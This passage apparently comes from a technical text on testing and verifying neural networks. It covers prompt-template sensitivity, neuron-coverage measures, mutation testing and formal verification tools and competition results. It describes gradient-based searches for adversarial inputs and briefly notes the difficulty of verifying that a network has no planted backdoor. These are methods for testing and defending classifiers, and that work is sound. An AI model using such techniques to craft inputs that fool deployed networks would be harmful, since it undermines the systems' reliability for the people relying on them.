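How often a change of template reverses the ranking of two models depends on how much the template affects their scores. Suppose two models average 82% and 80% over many templates, and their scores vary independently, each following a bell curve. The weaker model scores higher on about 24% of templates if each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, but on only about 0.2% if the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Reversals are common in some settings. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts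 altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two models with nearly equal scores is enough to count.

Evaluators would therefore give a more informative report if they ran all the models on the same set of templates and gave each model's average score and standard deviation. They would also state how the software marked the answers, and read a sample of the failures to see whether the answers were wrong or only in the wrong form. The lowest score is worth reporting too, but like robust accuracy it is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, because an untested template might produce a lower one.

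None of these figures measures how often individual answers change. For that, testers can report the share of questions that a model gets right under every template. This matters because someone with a medical question usually asks it once, in their own words, and a stable average is little help if the answer to their question depends on the wording.

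## Can coverage measures show that a network has been tested enough?

Code coverage shows which lines of a program no test has run, and so where testing can't yet have revealed a mistake. This doesn't help with most networks, because a single input runs all the code. Most coverage measures for networks instead record how the outputs of neurons vary over a test suite, on the theory that a suite that leaves many neurons inactive also leaves much of the network's behaviour untested.

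### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues introduced the first of these measures, neuron coverage, in DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Bollig's first small network, which returns the larger of two numbers, has four neurons if the output counts as one. Their values for three possible tests are:

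| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 and 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −1 and −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

With t = 0, the top two tests cover h₁, h₂ and y, so their neuron coverage is 75%. They don't cover h₃, where they earlier missed a wrong weight of −5 despite running every line of code. Replacing the inputs 4 and 9 with −1 and −2 raises coverage to 100%. The network then returns −9, which exposes the wrong weight, as the measure's inventors hoped.

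But the new pair of tests can still miss a serious fault. Suppose someone enters both of h₁'s weights as 0 and its bias as 1, so that h₁ always outputs 1. The network now computes x₂ + 1. It still returns 3 for the inputs 3 and 2, and −1 for −1 and −2, so both tests pass with every neuron covered, even though the network wrongly returns 10 for 4 and 9.

Measured coverage also depends heavily on the threshold t. With t = 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code but covered less than 34% of the neurons in every network they tested. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of 100-image suites on eight networks, after scaling the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1. On average, the suites covered 86% of neurons with t = 0, 23% with t = 0.2, 5% with t = 0.5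 and 1% with t = 0.75. For four of the networks, coverage at t = 0 was about 95% or more. The same 100 images can therefore give nearly complete coverage or almost none, depending on t, and there is no agreed way to choose t.

### A search for disagreement and coverage

DeepXplore also uses neuron coverage to generate tests. Because it relies on differential testing, it needs several networks trained for the same job. For photographs, the search works like this:

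1. Take a photograph to which all the networks give the same label, c.
2. Pick one network at random, and pick a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Follow the gradient to change the photograph so that this quantity rises: (sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for c) + λ₂ × (the idle neuron's output).
4. Keep each change realistic. One setting only lets the picture become lighter or darker, and another only changes a small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the camera.
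5. When the networks disagree, add the altered photograph to the suite.

The search found thousands of failures in 15 networks, taking less than a second per failure on average on a laptop. Its tests also covered about a third more neurons than the same number of random inputs.

This doesn't show that coverage helped to find the failures. The first two terms of the formula direct the search toward disagreement even without the third, and Pei and colleagues note that a smaller λ₂, which gives coverage less weight, produces more disagreements. They included coverage for variety, because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault.

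### Ranges and pairs

*DeepGauge*, a 2018 paper by Lei Ma and colleagues, replaced the single threshold with each neuron's normal range. The tester runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron. For k-multisection coverage, the tester then divides each range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

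Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond the range instead:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and this range is divided into k = 5 equal sections. Tests that give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 cover two of the five sections, and the 12, which is above the range, counts towards boundary coverage. If the neuron is a ReLU, its output cannot be below 0, so full boundary coverage is impossible. Another version of boundary coverage avoids this problem by counting only outputs above the range.

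All these measures assess neurons one at a time, so they can miss mistakes that occur only when certain neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red, and which mistakes a clown's red-nosed face for a car. Random testing would probably miss this mistake because few photographs activate both neurons. Neuron coverage could miss it too, because an ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons.

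Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, turned to pairs of neurons and adapted MC/DC, the aviation measure that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision on its own. Take a neuron a in one layer and a neuron b in the next. A suite covers the pair if it contains two tests between which:

- a switches on or off
- every other neuron in a's layer stays on or stays off
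- b switches on or off as well

Sign-sign coverage is the share of covered pairs. Three related measures replace one or both switches with a large change in value. Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage because b has to be on in one of the two tests, so a suite that covers every pair activates every neuron after the input layer.

It doesn't fully capture the idea behind MC/DC, though, as their worked example shows. In that example, the value that b receives before its ReLU is

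2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃

One test gives a₁ = 0.4 and zero for the others, so b receives 0.8 and is on. The other test gives a₂ = 2 and zero for the others, so b receives −14 and is off. The pair (a₁, b) counts as covered because a₁ switched off and a₂ did not switch, since its value of exactly 0 in the first test counts as on. But b turned off because a₂ rose. If a₁ alone had fallen to zero, b would have received 0 and still counted as on.

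Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small networks that classify digits. The tests covered between 87% and 100% of the pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and between 6% and 19% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. It is hard to know how much coverage helped to find these, because the search always looked for the closest two inputs that would cover a neuron pair, and looking for close inputs is already a good way to find adversarial examples. The measure also takes a lot of computation, because two neighbouring layers with 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs, and checking a suite means comparing its tests two at a time.

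### Distance from the training data

A test may be useful because it differs from anything the network met in training. Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, measures this difference inside the network. Each input leaves a trace, which is the list of outputs it produces in a chosen set of neurons. One version of the measure is a ratio of two distances:

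surprise = (distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace in the same class) / (distance from that training trace to the nearest one in another class)

If the network labels a photograph "chair", the nearest training chair is 2 away, and that chair is 10 away from the nearest training example with a different label, the surprise is 0.2. A photograph whose nearest training chair is 8 away might score 0.8.

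To turn these scores into coverage, the tester divides the range from zero to a maximum score into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A suite then needs both ordinary and unusual inputs to score well. The tester again chooses the maximum and the number of buckets. The comparison can also be slow. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that the ratio version took more than 12 hours to assess one suite against a million training photographs, while some other measures took minutes.

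### Measuring spread without thresholds

Yuan and colleagues object that thresholds and buckets discard information, and that the neurons in a layer work together and so belong in one calculation. Their own measure, NLC (for "neural coverage"), uses covariance. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. For a layer with m neurons,

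NLC of the layer = (sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over all i and j) / m²

The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

They compared three test suites for a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. One held 17,500 real reviews. The other two held copies of 100 texts with the words shuffled. The smaller of these was the same size as the real suite, and the larger was ten times that size. Relative to the training data, the real reviews raised NLC by 1,280, the large shuffled suite by 133 and the small one by 11. Neuron coverage rose most for the large shuffled suite at all three thresholds they tried.

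NLC has a basic defect as a measure of coverage, however. Running another test can't undo what earlier tests have covered, so coverage should never fall when a suite grows. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give a simple case where NLC falls. Two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, so its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to

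(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem, and their software ignores any input that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs 5 and −5 come first, the variance rises from 25 to 62.5 when 10 and −10 are added. If 10 and −10 come first, the variance starts at 100 and the software ignores 5 and −5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC was up to 10.4% below the highest. For test sets of small photographs, the gap was at most 4.2%.

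NLC also has no maximum, so a tester who reaches a value of 1,280 can't tell how much is left to cover. Layers contribute unequally to that value. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. They suggest reporting each layer separately, as programmers do with code coverage for each file.

Measures that count covered neurons or sections don't have the first two defects. They never fall as a test suite grows, they don't depend on the order of the tests, and they can't exceed 100%. A tester could use them to decide when to stop testing if a higher figure means a better suite.

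### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by deliberately raising neuron coverage. They began each suite with 100 images spread evenly over the classes and altered them with one of two gradient attacks, PGD or Carlini–Wagner. They gave the attack a second goal, to spread activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, and varied its weight. Four of the eight networks classified digits, two classified small colour photographs and two steered a car. The experiment produced 2,095 suites, with more than 200,000 images in total.

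For each suite, they measured the share of altered images that the network got wrong, how natural the images looked by two standard scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of these properties, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
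|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Most of the correlations with failures were weak, and could differ in sign even between two similar networks. On average, the attack fooled the networks on 65% of images when it ignored coverage and 35% when it gave coverage the highest weight.

This drop is weaker evidence against neuron coverage than it looks, because an attack with two goals will usually do worse at each than an attack with one. Almost any second goal might have reduced the number of failures. The experiment is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about whether high coverage is a good sign in a suite that someone collected for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise warn against making neuron coverage the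 objective, but don't call it useless. They point out that research on ordinary programs has also found little correlation between code coverage and defects found.

### Coverage in language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of seven coverage measures on transformers, the family of networks that includes chatbots. The test used six models and six datasets. The models are old and small by current standards, and the largest has 7 billion parameters.

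The first experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. Coverage usually rose, sometimes by a lot. For Llama-2, one set of adversarial texts raised boundary coverage from 45% to 68%. Earlier researchers had taken such increases as a sign that a coverage measure detects errors.

The rise might also have come from adding any new texts at all. To check, Ren and colleagues added 5,000 copies with similar edits that left the model's answer unchanged. In one of their examples, misspelling "How" as "Htow" is harmless, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes the answer. For models built like Llama-2, coverage rose by these numbers of percentage points:

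| Measure | Adding harmless edits | Adding edits that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

Neuron coverage with a high threshold responded more to errors in these models, but hardly at all in the other two designs. Averaged over every measure and design, errors added only 0.32 percentage points according to the paper's summary, or 0.28 according to its results section. Many of these small differences were statistically reliable, so coverage is related to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to use. If adding tests raises boundary coverage by 22 points, nearly all of the rise is due to the tests being new.

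Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the creation of tests. They started with 1,000 texts and made random edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or changing the tense. In the guided versions, a text that raised coverage went back into the queue for further editing. Each method produced 10,000 texts:

| Method | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Random edits | 1,589 |
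| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by outputs above the normal range | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than random editing, which is well within what chance would produce. The three measures together found 456 more, a gain of 4.56 percentage points or about 29%. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, a figure that appears nowhere in the results.)

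Some of that gain may have little to do with coverage. The guided methods could edit the same text several times, while the random method edited the original texts. Heavier editing is more likely to change a model's answer, but also the meaning of the text, in which case the new answer may be right. A fairer baseline would put randomly chosen edited texts back in the queue at the same rate as the guided methods.

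These results don't really conflict with those of Harel-Canada and colleagues. Aiming for coverage hindered a gradient attack that was already good at finding failures, but it helped somewhat with random editing, which wasn't good at finding them. A tester who has access to the gradient has little reason to aim for coverage instead.

### Planting faults on purpose

Most of these experiments count adversarial examples as the faults to find, though developers also worry about mislabelled training data and badly chosen training settings. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures against a wider range of faults, either real or planted by researchers.

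Mutation testing, which began with ordinary programs, means planting faults to judge a test suite. The tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if a test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant. The share of mutants killed is the suite's mutation score. Two mutants of the parcel-fee function appeared earlier, one with `w >= 5` instead of `w > 5` and one with `price = 90` instead of `price = 9`. The tests at 3, 25 and 40 kg have full branch coverage but kill neither. Adding tests at 5 and 12 kg kills both.

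*DeepMutation*, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, brought mutation testing to neural networks. It can change the training data or training program and then train a new network, or it can alter a trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights. DeepCrime, a 2021 tool by Nargiz Humbatova, Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella, introduces faults that imitate developers' common mistakes and then retrains the network.

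Retraining creates a statistical problem. Training starts from random parameters, so two networks trained the same way will disagree on some inputs. If one changed answer were enough to kill a mutant, a large test suite would kill nearly every mutant, even a network retrained with no fault added.

Comparing accuracy instead is also unreliable if the tester trains each version only once. Suppose a correctly trained network averages 97.0% on a suite and a mutant averages 96.8%, and both figures vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The mutant will then beat the original in about one comparison out of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester would have to train each version about 36 times, which comes to more than 3,600 training runs for a hundred mutants. DeepCrime trains each version repeatedly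 and counts a mutant as killed only if the difference in accuracy is both statistically reliable and reasonably large. This is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, which may take months to train once.

Altering a trained network avoids retraining, so any difference in its answers comes from the alteration. But developers rarely introduce faults by changing individual weights, so a test suite that detects such changes may still miss the faults that matter in practice.

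In their work on NLC, Yuan and colleagues assumed that an ordinary test set reveals faults better than slightly altered images that the network still labels as before. Kim and colleagues checked this with DeepCrime. Among 101 mutants of a network that classifies small photographs, the ordinary images killed 44 and the altered ones 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they were worse.

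Both scores are also low, meaning that the ordinary test images failed to distinguish more than half of the mutants from the original. Some of those mutants may have been harmless, since a network can often learn well despite a minor flaw in its training, and missing a harmless change isn't a weakness in the test suite. But a mutation score, unlike neuron coverage, gives a tester a list of specific faults that the suite would have missed.

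### The case for measuring coverage

Defenders of coverage can reply that these experiments set too high a standard for it. Kim and colleagues criticise NLC, but they also argue that a suite's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A suite of only rare, difficult inputs may find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. On this view, testers should use coverage to measure how varied a suite is and other methods to find faults.

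Ren and colleagues found that most measures reflect variety. They compared a suite of 5,000 different texts with suites made by slightly editing a small subset of them, and checked whether each measure ranked the more varied suites higher. The measures did so in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for tasks such as translation. Most of the exceptions came from NLC or from neuron coverage with a threshold so low that every suite scored close to 100%.

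The measures were slightly better at reflecting the balance between classes. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases.

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the comparison of edited and original texts, which Ren and colleagues took from the work on NLC. They built suites of near-copies by adding noise to 100 photographs, then compared how often neurons produced each level of output on these suites and on the full test set. The difference was tiny when they chose the 100 photographs at random, but almost 200 times larger when all 100 came from a single cluster of similar images. A suite of near-copies can therefore exercise the neurons in much the same way as the full test set, if the originals are varied enough. A tester would still have good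 reason to prefer 5,000 different texts, but that reason comes from knowing how people made the suites rather than from the neurons' outputs.

Testers can also measure a test suite's variety without coverage. If a classifier is reasonably accurate, they can check whether the suite is balanced by counting how often the network gives each label, which takes almost no work. Coverage is more useful when there are no classes to count, as in translation, or when the inputs within a class differ in ways that nobody has listed.

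Ren and colleagues' most practical proposal is to use coverage to choose which inputs to label. Computing coverage requires only the network and the inputs, not labels. A company with 100,000 unlabelled road photographs and enough money to label 1,000 could pick the ones that add most to coverage, and so avoid paying people to label hundreds of nearly identical frames of the same motorway. Ren and colleagues didn't test this idea. Testing it would mean labelling two batches of the same size, one chosen by coverage and one at random, and counting the distinct failures each exposed.

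## Can a property be proved for every input in a region?

A test suite covers only the inputs in it, however carefully a tester chose them. Verification can cover every input in a region at once, as the argument about parcels of 6 to 20 kg did for the fee function. For a neural network, the problem has three parts:

- a region of inputs, such as every image within ε of a photograph of a chair
- a network whose parameters are fixed
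- a condition on the output, such as "the chair score is the highest"

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that every input in the region satisfies the condition or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it. If it runs out of time before doing either, the result is unknown.

Trying every input is impractical even for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. If each of its 3,072 brightness values may stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

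### Why the problem is hard

A network applies the same linear formula to all inputs that share an activation pattern, so within one pattern a verifier only has to check linear inequalities, which linear programming does quickly. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

Someone who guesses the right pattern can therefore confirm a violation quickly. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Proving that there is no violation is the complementary problem, so it is co-NP-complete. Every known method for either task takes exponential time in the worst case.

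The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. One standard puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m conditions of the form "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a network with one input z per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Two ReLUs turn the input into a signal:

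2 × max(0, z − ½) − 2 × max(0, z − 1)

This signal is 1 when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0. Two more ReLUs produce the opposite signal, for "not z". For each condition, another two ReLUs add up its three signals and cap the total at 1. The output node adds up these results, which gives the number of conditions satisfied. Fractional inputs can't produce a higher output than the true-or-false values they round to, so the property "the output is always below m" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 conditions needs only 1,201 nodes after the inputs, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

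Worst cases needn't be typical, though. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual comparison of verifiers, includes 100 networks built from random puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100 in the July 2026 results.

Wurm shows that verifying two other partial specifications, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, is also co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, and that an existing verifier for output ranges can check both without modification. Searching for a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the network misbehave whenever it appears in an input, is harder. The verifier has to determine whether a single pattern works on every input, and Wurm proves that a version of this problem is one level above robustness in the standard ranking of difficulty.

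### One property, three methods

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose a positive y means "chair" and a negative y means "television". For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1, so the label is "chair". The task is to prove that y stays above 0 when each input moves by at most ε = 0.3, so that x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8.

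The cheapest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.1. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives

y ≥ 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2

which proves nothing. The bound is too pessimistic because h₁ is 0.9 only if x₁ is 0.7, whereas h₂ is 1.1 only if x₁ is 1.3.

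Linear bounds avoid some of this pessimism by keeping track of the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive in the region, h₁ is always on and equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The other ReLU may be on or off. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so between −0.1 and 1.1 it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends:

h₂ ≤ (1.1 / 1.2) × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

Substituting this into y = h₁ − h₂ gives

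y ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are at their lowest values, 0.7 and 0.2, where it equals 0.35. That is above 0, so the property holds for every input in the region.

Splitting into cases gives the exact minimum of y. If x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ is on and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ < x₂, h₂ is off and y = x₁ + x₂. Both inputs are at least 0.7 in this case, so y is at least 1.4. The minimum over the region is therefore 0.4, reached at (1, 0.2), for example.

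The methods differ in how large a neighbourhood they can handle around the same input:

| Method | Lowest y at ε = 0.3 | Proves the property for every ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | at least −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | at least 0.35 | about 0.417 |
| Splitting into cases | exactly 0.4 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.5 the property is false, because the inputs 1 and 0 give y = 0. All three methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Only splitting is complete, meaning it can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. At ε = 0.45, for instance, the true minimum is 0.1 but the linear bound is −0.1, so a verifier that used only linear bounds could not determine whether the property holds.

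### From two ReLUs to thousands

Deep networks need more bookkeeping, because the input to each ReLU depends on the ReLUs in earlier layers. CROWN, a bound propagation method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every undecided ReLU with a straight line above or below its graph, until only a linear formula in the inputs remains.

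When the formula needs a line below the graph, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 will work. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to find the slopes that give the tightest final bound. Each replacement still loses some precision, and the losses add up over many layers.

Branch and bound combines these bounds with splitting:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole region. If it is above 0, the proof is finished.
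2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that could be on or off, and treat the two possibilities as separate cases.
3. Compute a bound for each case, and drop every case whose bound is above 0.
4. Split the remaining cases again. Stop when none are left or when a counterexample turns up.

With n undecided ReLUs there could be 2ⁿ cases, but a good bound removes many at once. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, processes batches of cases on a graphics processor. The β refers to a technique for including the "on" and "off" conditions in the bound.

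A verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. In the example with ε = 0.45, cutting the region in two at x₂ = 0.5 raises the linear bound to 0.1 in one half and about 0.73 in the other, which completes the proof. This works well with only a few inputs, but thousands of pixel values give too many directions to cut.

Constraint solvers approach the problem from the other side. They begin with an exact description of the network and then search it for a violation. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided ReLU gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. For h₂ in the example, with z standing for x₁ − x₂, the constraints are

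h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 1.1a, h₂ ≤ z + 0.1(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces h₂ to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces h₂ to be 0. A general-purpose solver that minimises y under these constraints finds the exact answer, 0.4. If a can also be a fraction, the minimum is 0.35, the same as the linear bound. Such solvers normally start by allowing fractions and then split on the switches, so they too use a form of branch and bound.

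Katz and colleagues' Reluplex method extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It first lets each ReLU's input z and output h vary independently and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints. It then repairs any pair that violates h = max(0, z), and splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repair. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of "on" and "off" states cannot satisfy the constraints, NeuralSAT records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

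Many verifiers look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, often with a gradient attack such as PGD, because a single bad input disproves the property. Failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. One tool in the competition, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

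### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, the prototype collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict". The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

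One of the ten properties is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". This covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, not just inputs close to one recorded encounter. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count 186 questions in the benchmark, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

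The competition now allows 116 seconds per question, so that the whole set fits into six hours. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions within that limit, according to Ladner and colleagues. They proved the property for 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, settled each of the first 45 questions in under three seconds, not counting startup time. Newer computers account for some of the improvement since 2017, and developers have also had years to adjust their tools to this benchmark.

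The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs, because each is a specific encounter in which a network breaks a written rule. An engineer can examine the encounter to judge whether the advice is dangerous or the rule is too strict. The 2026 competition also included 50 new monotonicity questions about networks from this system, and four tools found a violation in every one.

### What the annual competition measures

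A VNN-COMP question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it fails to decide, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, which the participants choose by vote, and nine in an extended track. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 questions in the regular track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092.

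In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The table shows the results for five of the tools.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

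SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but little more than a quarter as many proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

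The winner settled 94% of the questions, but that percentage isn't a reliable estimate for other networks. The people who propose a benchmark select its questions and time limits, and many of them develop verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. Selection can make the questions easier or harder. For example, the team made one set of small photographs harder by removing every image that CROWN could verify without splitting. Most teams also tune their tools to each benchmark, and an engineer would have to repeat that tuning for a new network.

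### How large can the network be?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle, as the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
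| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | up to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool proved all 18 properties for VGG16, a full-sized image classifier from 2014, even though it is by far the largest network in the table. Those properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole photograph. How hard a property is to prove depends mostly on how many ReLUs the allowed change could switch. If only one pixel varies slightly, nearly every ReLU in even a very large network stays on or stays off, so the network is almost linear within the region.

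The vision transformers are much smaller. Transformers multiply computed values together and apply softmax between their layers, and straight lines approximate these operations less closely than they approximate a ReLU. To make proofs feasible, the benchmark's designers limited the networks to two or three layers and let each brightness value change by only one step. The networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

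Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, although it came tenth overall. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. ACT's result is therefore weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. (Wrong verdicts and rounding errors come up again in the section on deployed networks.)

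No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign classifiers. These networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory. They replace the ReLU with a function that jumps between two values, and a straight line can't approximate a jump closely.

Undecided cases can make it impossible to say which of two networks is more robust. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that makes proofs easier, then ran the verification tool α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, after spending a total of about 35 days of computing time on them.

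Ladner and colleagues report the certified accuracy of two of these networks at ε = 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. It is 66.0% for the smaller network, where the verifier timed out on another 6.6% of images, and 60.3% for a wider one, where it timed out on another 14.3%. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the smaller network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

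### Proofs about language

The competition's one language benchmark, safeNLP, uses two very small networks. Each has about 4,000 parameters and sorts sentences into two classes. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions.

Each network's input is an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers, that a larger language model computes from a sentence. The benchmark's designers made many variations of a sentence by introducing typing errors, changing words or rephrasing it. They computed the variations' embeddings and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The property holds if the network puts every point in the box into the right class. In 2026 two tools settled all 1,080 questions, proving the property in 418 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 662.

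A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers any new paraphrase whose embedding falls inside the box, but it doesn't guarantee that a given paraphrase's embedding will fall there, because it doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

Proving something similar about a chatbot would be much harder. The network is many thousands of times larger, it contains the transformer steps that are already hard to handle at 70,000 parameters, and it runs once for every token of its answer. The number of possible edits also grows quickly with the length of the question. If each of 20 words can be kept or replaced with one of five acceptable synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions of the question, or about 3.7 million billion. Work on large models has started, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by Hai Duong,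 Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen on a bounding method for large GPT models. But nothing in the competition comes close to a proof about how a commercial chatbot behaves.

### How much do local proofs establish?

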